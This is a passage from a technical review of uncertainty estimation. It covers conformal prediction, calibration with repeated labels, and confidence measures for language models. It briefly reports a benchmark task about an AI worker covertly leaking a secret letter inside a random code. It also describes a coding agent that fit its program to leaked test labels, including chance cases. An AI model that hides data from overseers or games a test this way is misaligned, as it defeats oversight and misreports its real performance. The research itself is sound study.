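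Choosing the right functions matters in practice. In simulations with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found that two methods given the group memberships had accurate coverage within groups. Standard conformal prediction and a method that gives more weight to nearby calibration examples both did worse.

That last idea, localization, comes closest to per-input coverage but needs stronger assumptions. Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, prove that its coverage near a given input is close to the target if the distribution of nonconformity scores changes smoothly with the input. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, their bound on the error is

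$$h^{\beta}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n\,p_{\min}\,h^{d}}}$$

Here $h$ is the radius of the neighbourhood, $\beta$ measures smoothness, $d$ is now the number of input dimensions, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. A smaller radius shrinks the first term because the neighbours are more alike, but raises the second because there are fewer of them. With the best radius and $\beta=1$, halving the error takes about 8 times as much data in one dimension and about 4,000 times as much in ten.

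The quantity $p_{\min}$ is the lowest density of inputs in the region where the result applies. It must be above zero, and the bound becomes useless as it approaches zero. The theorem therefore helps least with unfamiliar inputs, for which calibration data are scarce. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) includes a localized method for smooth, low-dimensional problems, but keeps average coverage as its main guarantee because that also holds for complex inputs.

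Another group of methods changes the nonconformity score so that intervals widen where the model is extrapolating. *CREDO* (2026) represents epistemic uncertainty with a set of plausible predictive distributions instead of a single one. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) presents EPICSCORE, which fits a Bayesian model to the nonconformity scores and so adds uncertainty in regions with little data. EPICSCORE guarantees average coverage for any sample size, but it guarantees coverage at single inputs only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Widening intervals in sparse regions is a sensible response to ignorance, but how much to widen them depends on the Bayesian model, and extending EPICSCORE to distribution shift is still future work.

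## Testing uncertainty estimates with repeated labels and known probabilities

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can be wrong, but ordinary test data rarely expose these errors because they contain only one label per input. To detect them, researchers can use inputs with several independent labels, or simulated cases for which they know $p^*(x)$ exactly.

### Two opinions on one X-ray

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, imagine a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a doctor will say that a bone needs a cast. The model assigns a probability of 50 per cent to each scan in a large group. Perhaps every scan is ambiguous and doctors split evenly over it. Or perhaps half the scans clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly do not, but the model cannot tell them apart. With one label per scan, both scenarios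 produce an even mix of labels, so collecting more singly labelled scans would not show which is true.

A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan separates the scenarios:

| Scans | Both say "cast" | They disagree | Neither says "cast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half clearly yes, half clearly no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

These are the same probabilities as for two flips of the fair coin and of the two-headed or two-tailed coin.

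For a single scan, the chance that two independent labels are both positive is $p^*(x)^2$. Across the group, $P(1,1)$ is therefore the mean of $p^{*2}$, and $P(1)$ is the mean of $p^*$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(p^*)=P(1,1)-P(1)^2$$

The result is $0.25-0.25=0$ for the ambiguous scans and $0.5-0.25=0.25$ for the clear ones. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) uses this variance as the epistemic part of the group's total uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the mean of $p^*(1-p^*)$, which is half the rate at which the two labels disagree.

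The variance is also the grouping loss for squared error. Pairs of labels estimate all of this loss, whereas searching a network's features for regions with different accuracy gives only a lower bound. Of the 1,000 inputs with a score of 0.90, 900 have a true probability of 0.95 and 100 have 0.45. If each input had two labels, the model's top class would match both in 83.25 per cent of cases on average. Subtracting $0.90^2 = 0.81$ from 0.8325 gives 0.0225, the full grouping loss. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.005 with 1,000 pairs and 0.015 with 100. But the estimate doesn't identify which inputs cause the loss.

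### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson and colleagues also use pairs of labels in training. Their network jointly predicts two labels for the same input, so with ten classes it outputs 100 probabilities, one for each pair.

A model is second-order calibrated if it correctly estimates the mean and variance of the true probabilities among inputs that it treats alike. With more than two classes, it must also estimate the covariances correctly. This is provably equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of labels for the same input. Developers can therefore use familiar training methods, such as minimising the log loss, with pairs of labels instead of single labels.

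To get the variance for a label $y$, compare the model's prediction before and after it sees one of the two labels:

$$V(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x)\,\big(q(y\mid y,x)-q(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $q(y\mid y,x)$ is the probability that the second label is $y$ if the first was $y$. Johnson and colleagues compare a model given the first label to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the material. If a scan is ambiguous, one doctor's opinion leaves the prediction for the next doctor at 0.5, and $V$ is zero. If the scan is clear but the model cannot classify it, the first opinion moves the prediction from 0.5 to 1, and $V$ is $0.5\cdot(1-0.5)=0.25$.

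If the pair predictions are calibrated, $V$ equals the average squared error of the predicted probability. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share $\beta$ of inputs with the same report can then be off by $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ or more. With $V=0.0225$, at most 10 per cent can be off by 0.47 or more. In the example with a score of 0.90, exactly 10 per cent are off by 0.45, so the bound can be nearly tight.

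Pairs are useful even if the model is badly calibrated. Let $q$ be any prediction for an input with two independent labels, each 0 or 1. Both labels differ from $q$ by $p^*(x)-q$ on average, so

$$E\big[(Y_1-q)(Y_2-q)\mid x\big]=\big(p^*(x)-q\big)^2$$

The squared error for a single label, $(Y-q)^2$, includes the noise $p^*(1-p^*)$ as well as the model's true squared error. With two labels, the noise averages out, so the mean of the product $(Y_1-q)(Y_2-q)$ over a test set estimates the true squared error. Johnson and colleagues use such products to correct a model's reported variances and construct confidence intervals for $p^*(x)$ without assumptions about the form of the data. They note that Barber's 2020 impossibility theorem rules this out with single labels. Like conformal guarantees, these intervals hold for a chosen share of inputs, and there is no way to tell whether a particular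 input is among the failures.

They tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about 50 or more people. The task was to predict what fraction of people would choose each label. They used half of the photographs for training and validation and half for testing. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's estimated variance with its actual squared error, both summed over classes.

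| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

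The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder task, but its reported variance stayed the same. For pair prediction with SNGP, the reported variance was close to the actual error on both tasks. Overestimates and underestimates could cancel in these averages, so Johnson and colleagues also compared reported variance with squared error in bins. The average gap on the original task was 0.009 for pair prediction with SNGP, 0.039 for the ensemble and 0.377 for the evidential network. Extra data cannot explain the difference, because the other methods trained on the same labels but treated the two labels of an image as separate examples.

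The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs. On an unfamiliar input, the reported variance is an extrapolation, like any other output. For example, a network may learn from one hospital's scans that doctors agree on a certain kind of picture. It may then report a variance near zero for a similar picture from a new scanner, even if doctors would disagree about that picture.

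### What more than two labels add

Mean and variance do not determine the whole distribution of $p^*$. Consider two groups of scans, each with a mean of 0.5:

| Group | True probabilities | Variance | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | half 0.25, half 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.81 bits |
| B | one eighth 0, three quarters 0.5, one eighth 1 | 0.0625 | 0.75 bits |

A quarter of the scans in group B are clear-cut, while group A has none. With two or three labels per scan, the labels have the same distribution in both groups. Four labels per scan can distinguish the groups, because all four are positive 16.0 per cent of the time in group A and 17.2 per cent in group B.

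Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard. A model is higher-order calibrated if the second-order distribution it predicts matches the actual distribution of $p^*$ among the inputs that receive this prediction. The model's aleatoric estimate then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs, and its epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of their true probabilities from the mean. Both equalities hold for entropy, variance and any other concave measure of uncertainty, without assumptions about the data. Conversely, if the aleatoric estimates are right for every concave measure, the model is higher-order calibrated.

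The entropy split assigns 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty to a coin flip when every bias of the coin is equally likely. This figure may be wrong for any one coin, but it is the correct average for a bag of coins whose biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Nobody observes $p^*$ directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues work with $k$ independent labels per input. Their simplest method needs no retraining:

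1. Group the calibration inputs by the model's prediction.
2. For each input, compute the fraction of its $k$ labels in each class.
3. Use the collection of these fractions as the second-order prediction for every future input in the group.

If this collection matches the true distribution of $k$-label fractions to within $\varepsilon$, it matches the distribution of $p^*$ to within

$$\varepsilon+\frac{|\mathcal Y|}{2\sqrt k}$$

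where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes. The distance between two probability vectors here is the sum of the absolute differences, which for two classes is twice the difference in $p^*$. With two classes and $\varepsilon=0$, 25 labels per input guarantee an average error of at most 0.1 in $p^*$, and reducing this to 0.01 takes 2,500.

Squared-error measures need only two labels per input, because $p^*(1-p^*)$ involves only $p^*$ and its square, and $k$ labels determine the averages of the first $k$ powers of $p^*$. Using the raw fraction $f$ of positive labels in place of $p^*$ gives too low an estimate on average. For an ambiguous scan with $p^*=½$, two labels give $f$ equal to 0, ½ or 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so $f(1-f)$ averages ⅛, half the true value of ¼. Multiplying $f(1-f)$ by $k/(k-1)$ corrects this. Entropy has no such exact correction, because it is not a polynomial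 in $p^*$, and estimating it accurately takes more labels.

In the squared-error case, the average of $4p^*(1-p^*)$ can be estimated from how often two labels for the same input disagree. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating it to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 740 pairs in each group of inputs. The general formula from Ahdritz and colleagues gives a much more conservative figure of about 74,000, because it controls the error in the entire distribution of pairs. Learning the full distribution takes many more inputs when there are many classes and labels. Two labels from ten classes can produce 55 different sets of fractions, and ten labels can produce 92,378.

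Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, which has about 36,000 photographs of faces, each labeled ten times for the emotion shown. The table gives the average error of the aleatoric estimate, measured as entropy in natural units.

| Labels per image | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 4 | not tested | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.158 | not tested |
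| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | not tested |

With one label per image, the estimated noise is always zero because there is no second label to disagree with the first, so the error on FER+ is about as large as the average entropy of the labels, 0.6. On CIFAR-10H, two labels per image did no better than an ensemble of eight networks, which had an error of 0.308 without repeated labels. Five or more did better. The smallest errors in the table probably understate the true errors, because the reference probabilities also come from 10 or about 50 labels per image, and the entropy of a small sample of labels tends to be too low.

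The images with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty were mostly unusual views or close crops that people recognised easily. More training data could help with those. The most aleatoric images were mostly blurred or ambiguous, although one, of a cat in someone's arms, seemed clear but still divided the annotators.

### A test that ignores the spread

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a criterion that needs only one label per input. A model is epistemically calibrated, in this sense, if the outcome's frequency among inputs with the same second-order prediction equals the mean of that prediction. Hoarau proves that this is equivalent to a condition on the variance. Let $\phi$ be a random draw from the predicted distribution, $m$ its mean, and $r$ the frequency of the outcome among the inputs that receive this distribution. The condition is

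$$E\big[(r-\phi)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(\phi)$$

This condition holds exactly when $r=m$. The proof shows that the left-hand side always equals $(r-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\phi)$, so the variance cancels. A model with the right mean therefore passes whatever its reported spread, although Hoarau interprets the condition as a check that the reported uncertainty matches the actual error of the individual models in an ensemble.

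The X-ray example makes this concrete. In every row below, the mean prediction and the frequency of "cast" are both 0.5.

| Scans | Predicted distribution | Reported variance | Actual variance of $p^*$ | Hoarau's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | certainly 0.5 | 0 | 0 | holds |
| All ambiguous | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.25 | 0 | holds |
| Half clear yes, half clear no | certainly 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | holds |
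| Half clear yes, half clear no | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.25 | holds |

Pairs of labels for the same input would show which two reports are wrong, but no test based on single labels could, because single labels look the same in all four cases.

The criterion is still stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose an ensemble's average is 0.90 on all 1,000 inputs in the earlier example, but its members disagree more on the 100 unfamiliar ones. The ensemble passes ordinary calibration but fails Hoarau's criterion, because the outcome frequency is 0.95 for the distribution predicted on familiar inputs and 0.45 for the one predicted on unfamiliar inputs. The criterion thus detects whether the spread contains information missing from the mean, which methods such as JUCAL try to exploit. Hoarau proves that if a model meets the criterion, the spread gives no further information about the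 outcome once the mean is known.

In practice, Hoarau groups similar predictions into bins. Averaging each member's predictions within a bin removes some of the disagreement between members, so the measured error depends somewhat on the spread, but this effect vanishes as the bins narrow. In tests on CIFAR-10, where each task was to recognise one of the ten classes, Monte Carlo dropout and a similar method, DropConnect, had low errors, and random forests had a high one. Most reported accuracies were between 90 and 93 per cent, but always answering "no" would give 90 per cent. A model that always predicted 10 per cent would pass the test perfectly, whatever its spread.

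### Simulated cases with exact probabilities

Even 50 labels give only an estimate of $p^*(x)$, with a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this error in *ProbabilityBench* by simulating the cases. They fix the probabilities of all the underlying factors and the rule that determines the outcome, then write a short memo that reveals only some of the factors. They can then calculate $p^*(x)$ exactly by summing over all the hidden states that fit the memo.

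One of the three tasks concerns an AI worker that may have leaked a secret letter by placing it at a certain position in a file's random 16-letter code. The worker does this half the time. Suppose the memo narrows the secret letter down to four possibilities, and one of the four appears at that position. A leak always produces such a match, and chance produces one 4 times in 26, so the probability of a leak is

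$$\frac{1}{1+4/26}=\frac{26}{30}\approx0.87$$

The other tasks are to predict whether a journal accepts a paper and whether a company defaults on its debts. The memos do not state the rules, so models have to infer them from other memos with known outcomes.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with 25 such examples per case. Eight were ordinary language models, and eight were decision models, which return a probability directly instead of writing text. They scored each model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its predictions from the true probability. This divergence equals the expected log loss minus the lowest possible expected log loss. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two tasks. Cheaper decision models often gave the best results for their price.

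More examples did not always help. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 lowered the divergence of Jev, a decision model, from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, from 0.199 to 0.411. For scale, predicting 0.79 when the true probability is 0.5 gives a divergence of about 0.2. A model that always predicted the acceptance rate of 24.1 per cent, regardless of the memo, would be perfectly calibrated. Judging by the entropies that Dai and colleagues list, its divergence would be about 0.36, which is still lower than Luna's with 50 examples.

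Exact probabilities also show when a test score is too good. Dai and colleagues gave coding agents access to the test labels in some runs. One agent wrote a program that found the rule for leaks but also listed 11 test cases in which the letter had matched by chance. The program agreed with every recorded label, but its expected accuracy under the true probabilities was 96.2 per cent, below the 98.2 per cent that the best possible rule would achieve.

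Dai and colleagues then used the simulated data to test the measuring tools themselves:

- One common method estimates the lowest achievable error rate from how often neighbouring examples have different labels. In peer review and credit risk, its estimates were often too high even with 4,000 examples, because the nearest neighbours were not similar enough.
- The measured multicalibration error was above zero even for the true probabilities, which have none. The measure takes the largest gap over several hundred combinations of groups and bins, and some gaps are large by chance. A positive result therefore needs a comparison with what chance alone would produce.
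- A good fit to the fractions from a few repeated labels did not mean a good fit to the distribution of $p^*$. For credit risk with two labels, the average distance was 0.017 to the distribution of fractions but 0.144 to the distribution of true probabilities.

The last result agrees with the theory from Ahdritz and colleagues. Two labels on an ambiguous case give a fraction of 0 or 1 half the time, so the fractions are more spread out than the true probabilities. This result is still consistent with the claim that two labels are enough for squared-error measures, since those measures use only the first two moments and can correct for the extra spread.

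The benchmark is a limited test of epistemic uncertainty because it collects only a single probability from the 16 models and doesn't measure whether they can estimate how reliable that probability is. The memos also follow fixed templates, so a model's ranking may not carry over to real reviews or financial reports.

### When a second label is impossible

Repeated labels are easiest to collect when the label is someone's judgement, because several people can judge the same picture. They are also available when a small model learns to imitate a large one, because the large model can answer the same question many times. But a patient has only one outcome after an operation, and a company either defaults this year or does not. Ahdritz and colleagues consider this limit inherent to the problem, because if a model cannot distinguish two kinds of patient and each patient has one outcome, the data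 cannot show whether all the patients have the same risk.

Expert opinions are an imperfect substitute for observed outcomes because they record what experts judge to be right. Several doctors can say whether they would prescribe a cast, but nobody can observe the same fracture healing both with and without one. If all the doctors share a mistaken rule, their labels will agree perfectly, and a model that learns the rule will have an epistemic variance of zero.

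The labels must also be independent given the input. Suppose every scan is ambiguous because half of all doctors always prescribe a cast and the other half never do. Two randomly chosen doctors disagree half the time, so the formula correctly gives a variance of zero. If both labels come from the same doctor, they always agree, and the formula gives a variance of 0.25, as if every scan were clear-cut.

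Where an input can be labeled twice, the second label uses budget that could have gone to a new input. A thousand labels can cover 1,000 scans once, which gives the model more variety to learn from, or 500 scans twice, which makes it possible to check what the model does not know. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open which balance is best. One practical compromise is to train on single labels and reserve repeated labels for a calibration set, since their simplest method needs repeated labels only there.

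When an outcome happens only once, the remaining option is to treat similar cases as repeats of each other. Perez-Lebel and colleagues do this when they compare accuracy between regions of a network's feature space. This can show that some patients with the same predicted risk have different true risks, but it can't show that the rest have the same true risk.

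## Language models: several right answers and unknown answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Its probability for a particular answer can therefore be low for reasons other than lack of knowledge. The question may have many right answers, like a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. The question may also be unclear, so that the right answer depends on what the user meant. Or the model may divide its probability between wordings with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

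### Three measures of confidence

The most direct measure of a language model's uncertainty is token probability. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of about 0.65. Long answers and answers that can be worded in many equivalent ways tend to have low probabilities.

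Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording by measuring agreement between sampled answers. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, compute it in three steps:

1. Draw ten answers from the model at random, according to its own probabilities.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Find the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

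Suppose the ten answers are "Paris" five times, "The capital is Paris" four times and "Lyon" once. Estimated from these frequencies, the entropy over wordings is 1.36 bits. After grouping the answers by meaning, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

Stated confidence is the easiest measure to obtain. The user asks the model for the probability that its answer is right. This takes a single reply and doesn't require token probabilities, which many commercial services hide. But the model generates this number as text, like the rest of the reply, and it need not match the model's accuracy.

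None of these measures uses information from outside the model. Unlike ten repeated labels for one input, ten sampled answers all come from the model's own distribution, so they cannot reveal $p^*(x)$. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Agreement between samples can still be a good guide if each question has only one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Illusion of Certainty* for one measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution over answers and the predicted one. They call this divergence epistemic uncertainty, and it equals the log loss when there is only one right answer.

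When a question has one right answer, high entropy guarantees some log loss. If there are two candidate answers and the entropy is at least 0.88 bits, neither has a probability above 0.7, so the loss is at least 0.51 bits. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a low loss, because the model may be confidently wrong, but a model with a low average loss can't be confidently wrong very often. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 nats, and for 80 per cent of questions the model gives one answer a probability of at least 95 per cent. Each wrong answer among these has a loss of at least 3.0 nats, so at least 87 per cent of the confident answers must be right.

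Both arguments fail when several answers are right. One of the test questions asks for the name of one princess in the film *Frozen*, and Tomov and colleagues put the true distribution at 67 per cent Elsa and 33 per cent Anna. Here are two possible predictions, with entropy and error in bits:

| Predicted Elsa / Anna | Entropy | Error if only Elsa is right | Error if the true split is 67 / 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
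| 67% / 33% | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.29 |

The prediction with higher entropy has the larger error if only Elsa is right, but the smaller error if both names are right. No other function of the predicted probabilities can determine the error either, because the same prediction can be right for one true distribution and badly wrong for another. For any prediction over $K$ answers, there is a true distribution with zero error and another with an error of at least $\log K$.

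To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distributions by counting how often Wikipedia states each answer. For *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and used TriviaQA for questions with one right answer. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each with and without instruction tuning. The table shows how often, given two questions, a method ranked the one with the larger error as more uncertain, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover the different models or, for the ensemble, its different versions.

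| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Highest answer probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Small network reading the model's activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information in an ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Performance fell as the true distributions became more spread out, and for the most ambiguous questions many methods ranked the errors in reverse.

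These results show that the methods don't predict distance from the Wikipedia frequencies. But that distance is a questionable measure of ignorance, because a model that always answers "Elsa" is right every time, however often Wikipedia mentions Anna. Tomov and colleagues found similar frequencies in other text collections, and their conclusions held when they perturbed the estimates. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies even with unlimited data.

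The result for ensembles also depends on how error is defined. Suppose the true distribution is split evenly between two answers, and each of two ensemble members is certain of a different one. Their average then has no error, but their mutual information is at its maximum. Tomov and colleagues count this as a failure, although the high mutual information correctly indicates that the individual members are wrong.

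Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, do not need a true distribution because they accept any right answer. They built 539 sets of three related questions, with one question that has a single right answer, one that has several, and one that lacks information needed to answer it. To create a question with several right answers, they changed one about the two main factions in the English Civil War into a request to name one of them.

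The best measure differed between the three kinds of question. Methods that combine token probabilities with agreement worked best for questions with a single answer. With several right answers, token-based measures could do better, because two samples that disagree may both be right. For unclear questions, stated confidence did well, especially in the larger models. The models usually picked one interpretation of an unclear question and answered without asking what the user meant. All three were small models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

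### Separating unclear questions from missing knowledge

A model needs to distinguish unclear questions from missing knowledge so that it can ask for clarification in the first case and search or decline to answer in the second. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) introduced a way to do this. The method generates several clarified versions of a question and has the model answer each. It then splits the entropy as for an ensemble, using clarifications instead of members, but reverses the labels on the two parts. Disagreement between clarifications counts as aleatoric because it comes from the question, and the uncertainty that remains after clarification counts as epistemic.

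Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film of *The Jungle Book*, and Scarlett Johansson voiced it in the 2016 film. If a question about who voiced the snake doesn't specify the film, a model that has learned both answers and assigns the films equal probability has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. But a model that has learned only the 2016 answer may answer "Scarlett Johansson" for both films. Both kinds of uncertainty then come out as zero, because the model's lack of knowledge about the 1967 film hides the ambiguity.

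Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, therefore leave out the answers. They group clarifications by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. Across three benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B, this method ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 63 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the best method that uses answers. On AmbigQA the two approaches were practically tied. The clearer benefit is that the new method generates between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as much text.

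Nahum and colleagues also report that their ambiguity scores are less correlated with estimates of missing knowledge, and treat this as a sign of better separation between the two. This is weak evidence, because ambiguity and missing knowledge need not be independent. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that models tested on AmbigQA and TriviaQA were less accurate on ambiguous questions, even though any listed answer counted as right.

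Whether a clarification would help also depends on what the model can answer. In *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), a model lists possible answers several times, then writes a clarified question for each answer and responds to it repeatedly. An answer stays on the list if it is the most frequent response to its clarified question and makes up at least a set share of the responses. The model should decline if no answers remain, give the answer if one remains, and ask what the user meant if several remain.

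This procedure usually chose between the three actions better than a model instructed to apply the rule directly. It was less reliable at recovering the full list of answers. On 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, it found exactly the right set in 20 per cent of cases with GPT-5.5, compared with 17 per cent when the model listed all plausible answers once. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 28 and 12 per cent. Tang and colleagues attribute part of the remaining error to incomplete reference answers in AmbigQA. They also note that a stable factual mistake can pass the check, because the model gives the same wrong answer after clarification.

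Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether knowing that a question is ambiguous helps predict errors. They trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, then weighted their predictions by the estimated probability that a question was ambiguous. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. A score of 0 means rejecting answers by predicted error is no better than rejecting them at random, and 1 means it rejects all wrong answers before any correct ones.

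| Signal and dataset | Without ambiguity | With estimated ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Six measures combined, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| Six measures combined, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gains are large for semantic entropy alone but small once the predictor has all six measures. Estimated ambiguity often helped more than the labels, which is surprising because the estimates were poor. They ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one about 73 per cent of the time on AmbigQA and 62 per cent on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The estimate may also contain information about difficulty in general, in which case only part of the improvement comes from separating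 ambiguity from ignorance.

### Different topics, same confidence

Even if every question is clear and has one right answer, stated confidence can be right on average and wrong for each topic. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, give an example with four answers, all with a stated confidence of 0.8:

| Group | True probabilities of being right | Group average | Error of the stated 0.8 |
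|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.65 | 15 points too high |
| Two | 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.95 | 15 points too low |
| All | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.80 | none |

The grouping loss is 0.025, the variance of the four probabilities. Calibrating each group separately would change the confidence to 0.65 in one group and 0.95 in the other, which would remove 0.0225 of the loss. The remaining 0.0025 comes from differences within the groups.

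Real questions don't come with such groups, so Manggala and colleagues construct them. A small language model, DistilBERT, converts each question and its answer into 768 numbers, and a tree divides the resulting space into regions of similar pairs. In the simplest version, each region gets its own calibration map, which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and replaces each answer's confidence with the observed accuracy of its bin. The regions don't overlap, so the method doesn't need the repeated corrections of multicalibration.

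Small groups are a problem, as with other group guarantees. Manggala and colleagues recommend about 500 examples per bin for a calibration set of 20,000, to keep the error in every bin within 10 points. A second version therefore first fits a curve for each region, using information from the other regions as well, and then uses the curve's values in place of the recorded outcomes.

They tested older Mistral and Gemma models on five question sets. The table gives results for MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, with confidence stated as a number. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within the regions.

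| Calibration | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| One map for all questions (Platt scaling) | 0.258 | 0.228 |
| Separate map for each region | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Separate maps with shared information | 0.149 | 0.151 |

Calibrating by region with shared information reduced the error by 34 to 42 per cent compared with Platt scaling. Some of this advantage is expected, because the error is measured over the same regions that the method calibrates.

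Manggala and colleagues also measured accuracy above a series of confidence thresholds, averaged over the thresholds. For Mistral, this was 0.255 without calibration, 0.306 with the last method and 0.126 with Platt scaling. Platt scaling with a positive slope cannot change the order of the answers, but it can lower this measure by changing how many answers exceed each threshold. When confidence was stated in words, Mistral scored 0.269 both with the last method and without calibration, so the practical benefit is less certain than the lower error suggests.

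Question difficulty creates the same problem as topic. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found an average confidence of 88 per cent and an accuracy of 79 per cent. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Lowering every confidence by 9 points would correct the average but increase the underconfidence on the easier questions.

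One of their tests, like the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, has known probabilities. Given a person's sex and current age, the model predicts the age at which they will die and gives a probability that the prediction is within a certain number of years. Life tables give the correct probability. For a margin of one year, the models gave an average probability of 34 per cent, but the correct figure was about 10 per cent. Over all margins, the calibration error averaged 0.037 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.150 for the others.

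### Questions nobody could answer

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) is a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A quarter of them are "unknowable", meaning that a model has no way of knowing the answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The others cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and the exact wording of well-known texts.

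They tested 15 models three times each and scored stated confidence by its average squared error, the Brier score. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25 per cent gives 0.1875. These are some of the results:

| Model or person | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
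| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, although it was one of Google's most recent models in the test. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation. The human score is only a rough comparison because it comes from one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

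The kiosk had a definite colour, so the uncertainty about it is entirely epistemic. Models typically stated 25 per cent confidence for such questions, which is appropriate for someone with no reason to prefer any option. But the stronger models were right much more often than that, perhaps because some wrong options were less plausible than others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues therefore call these models underconfident.

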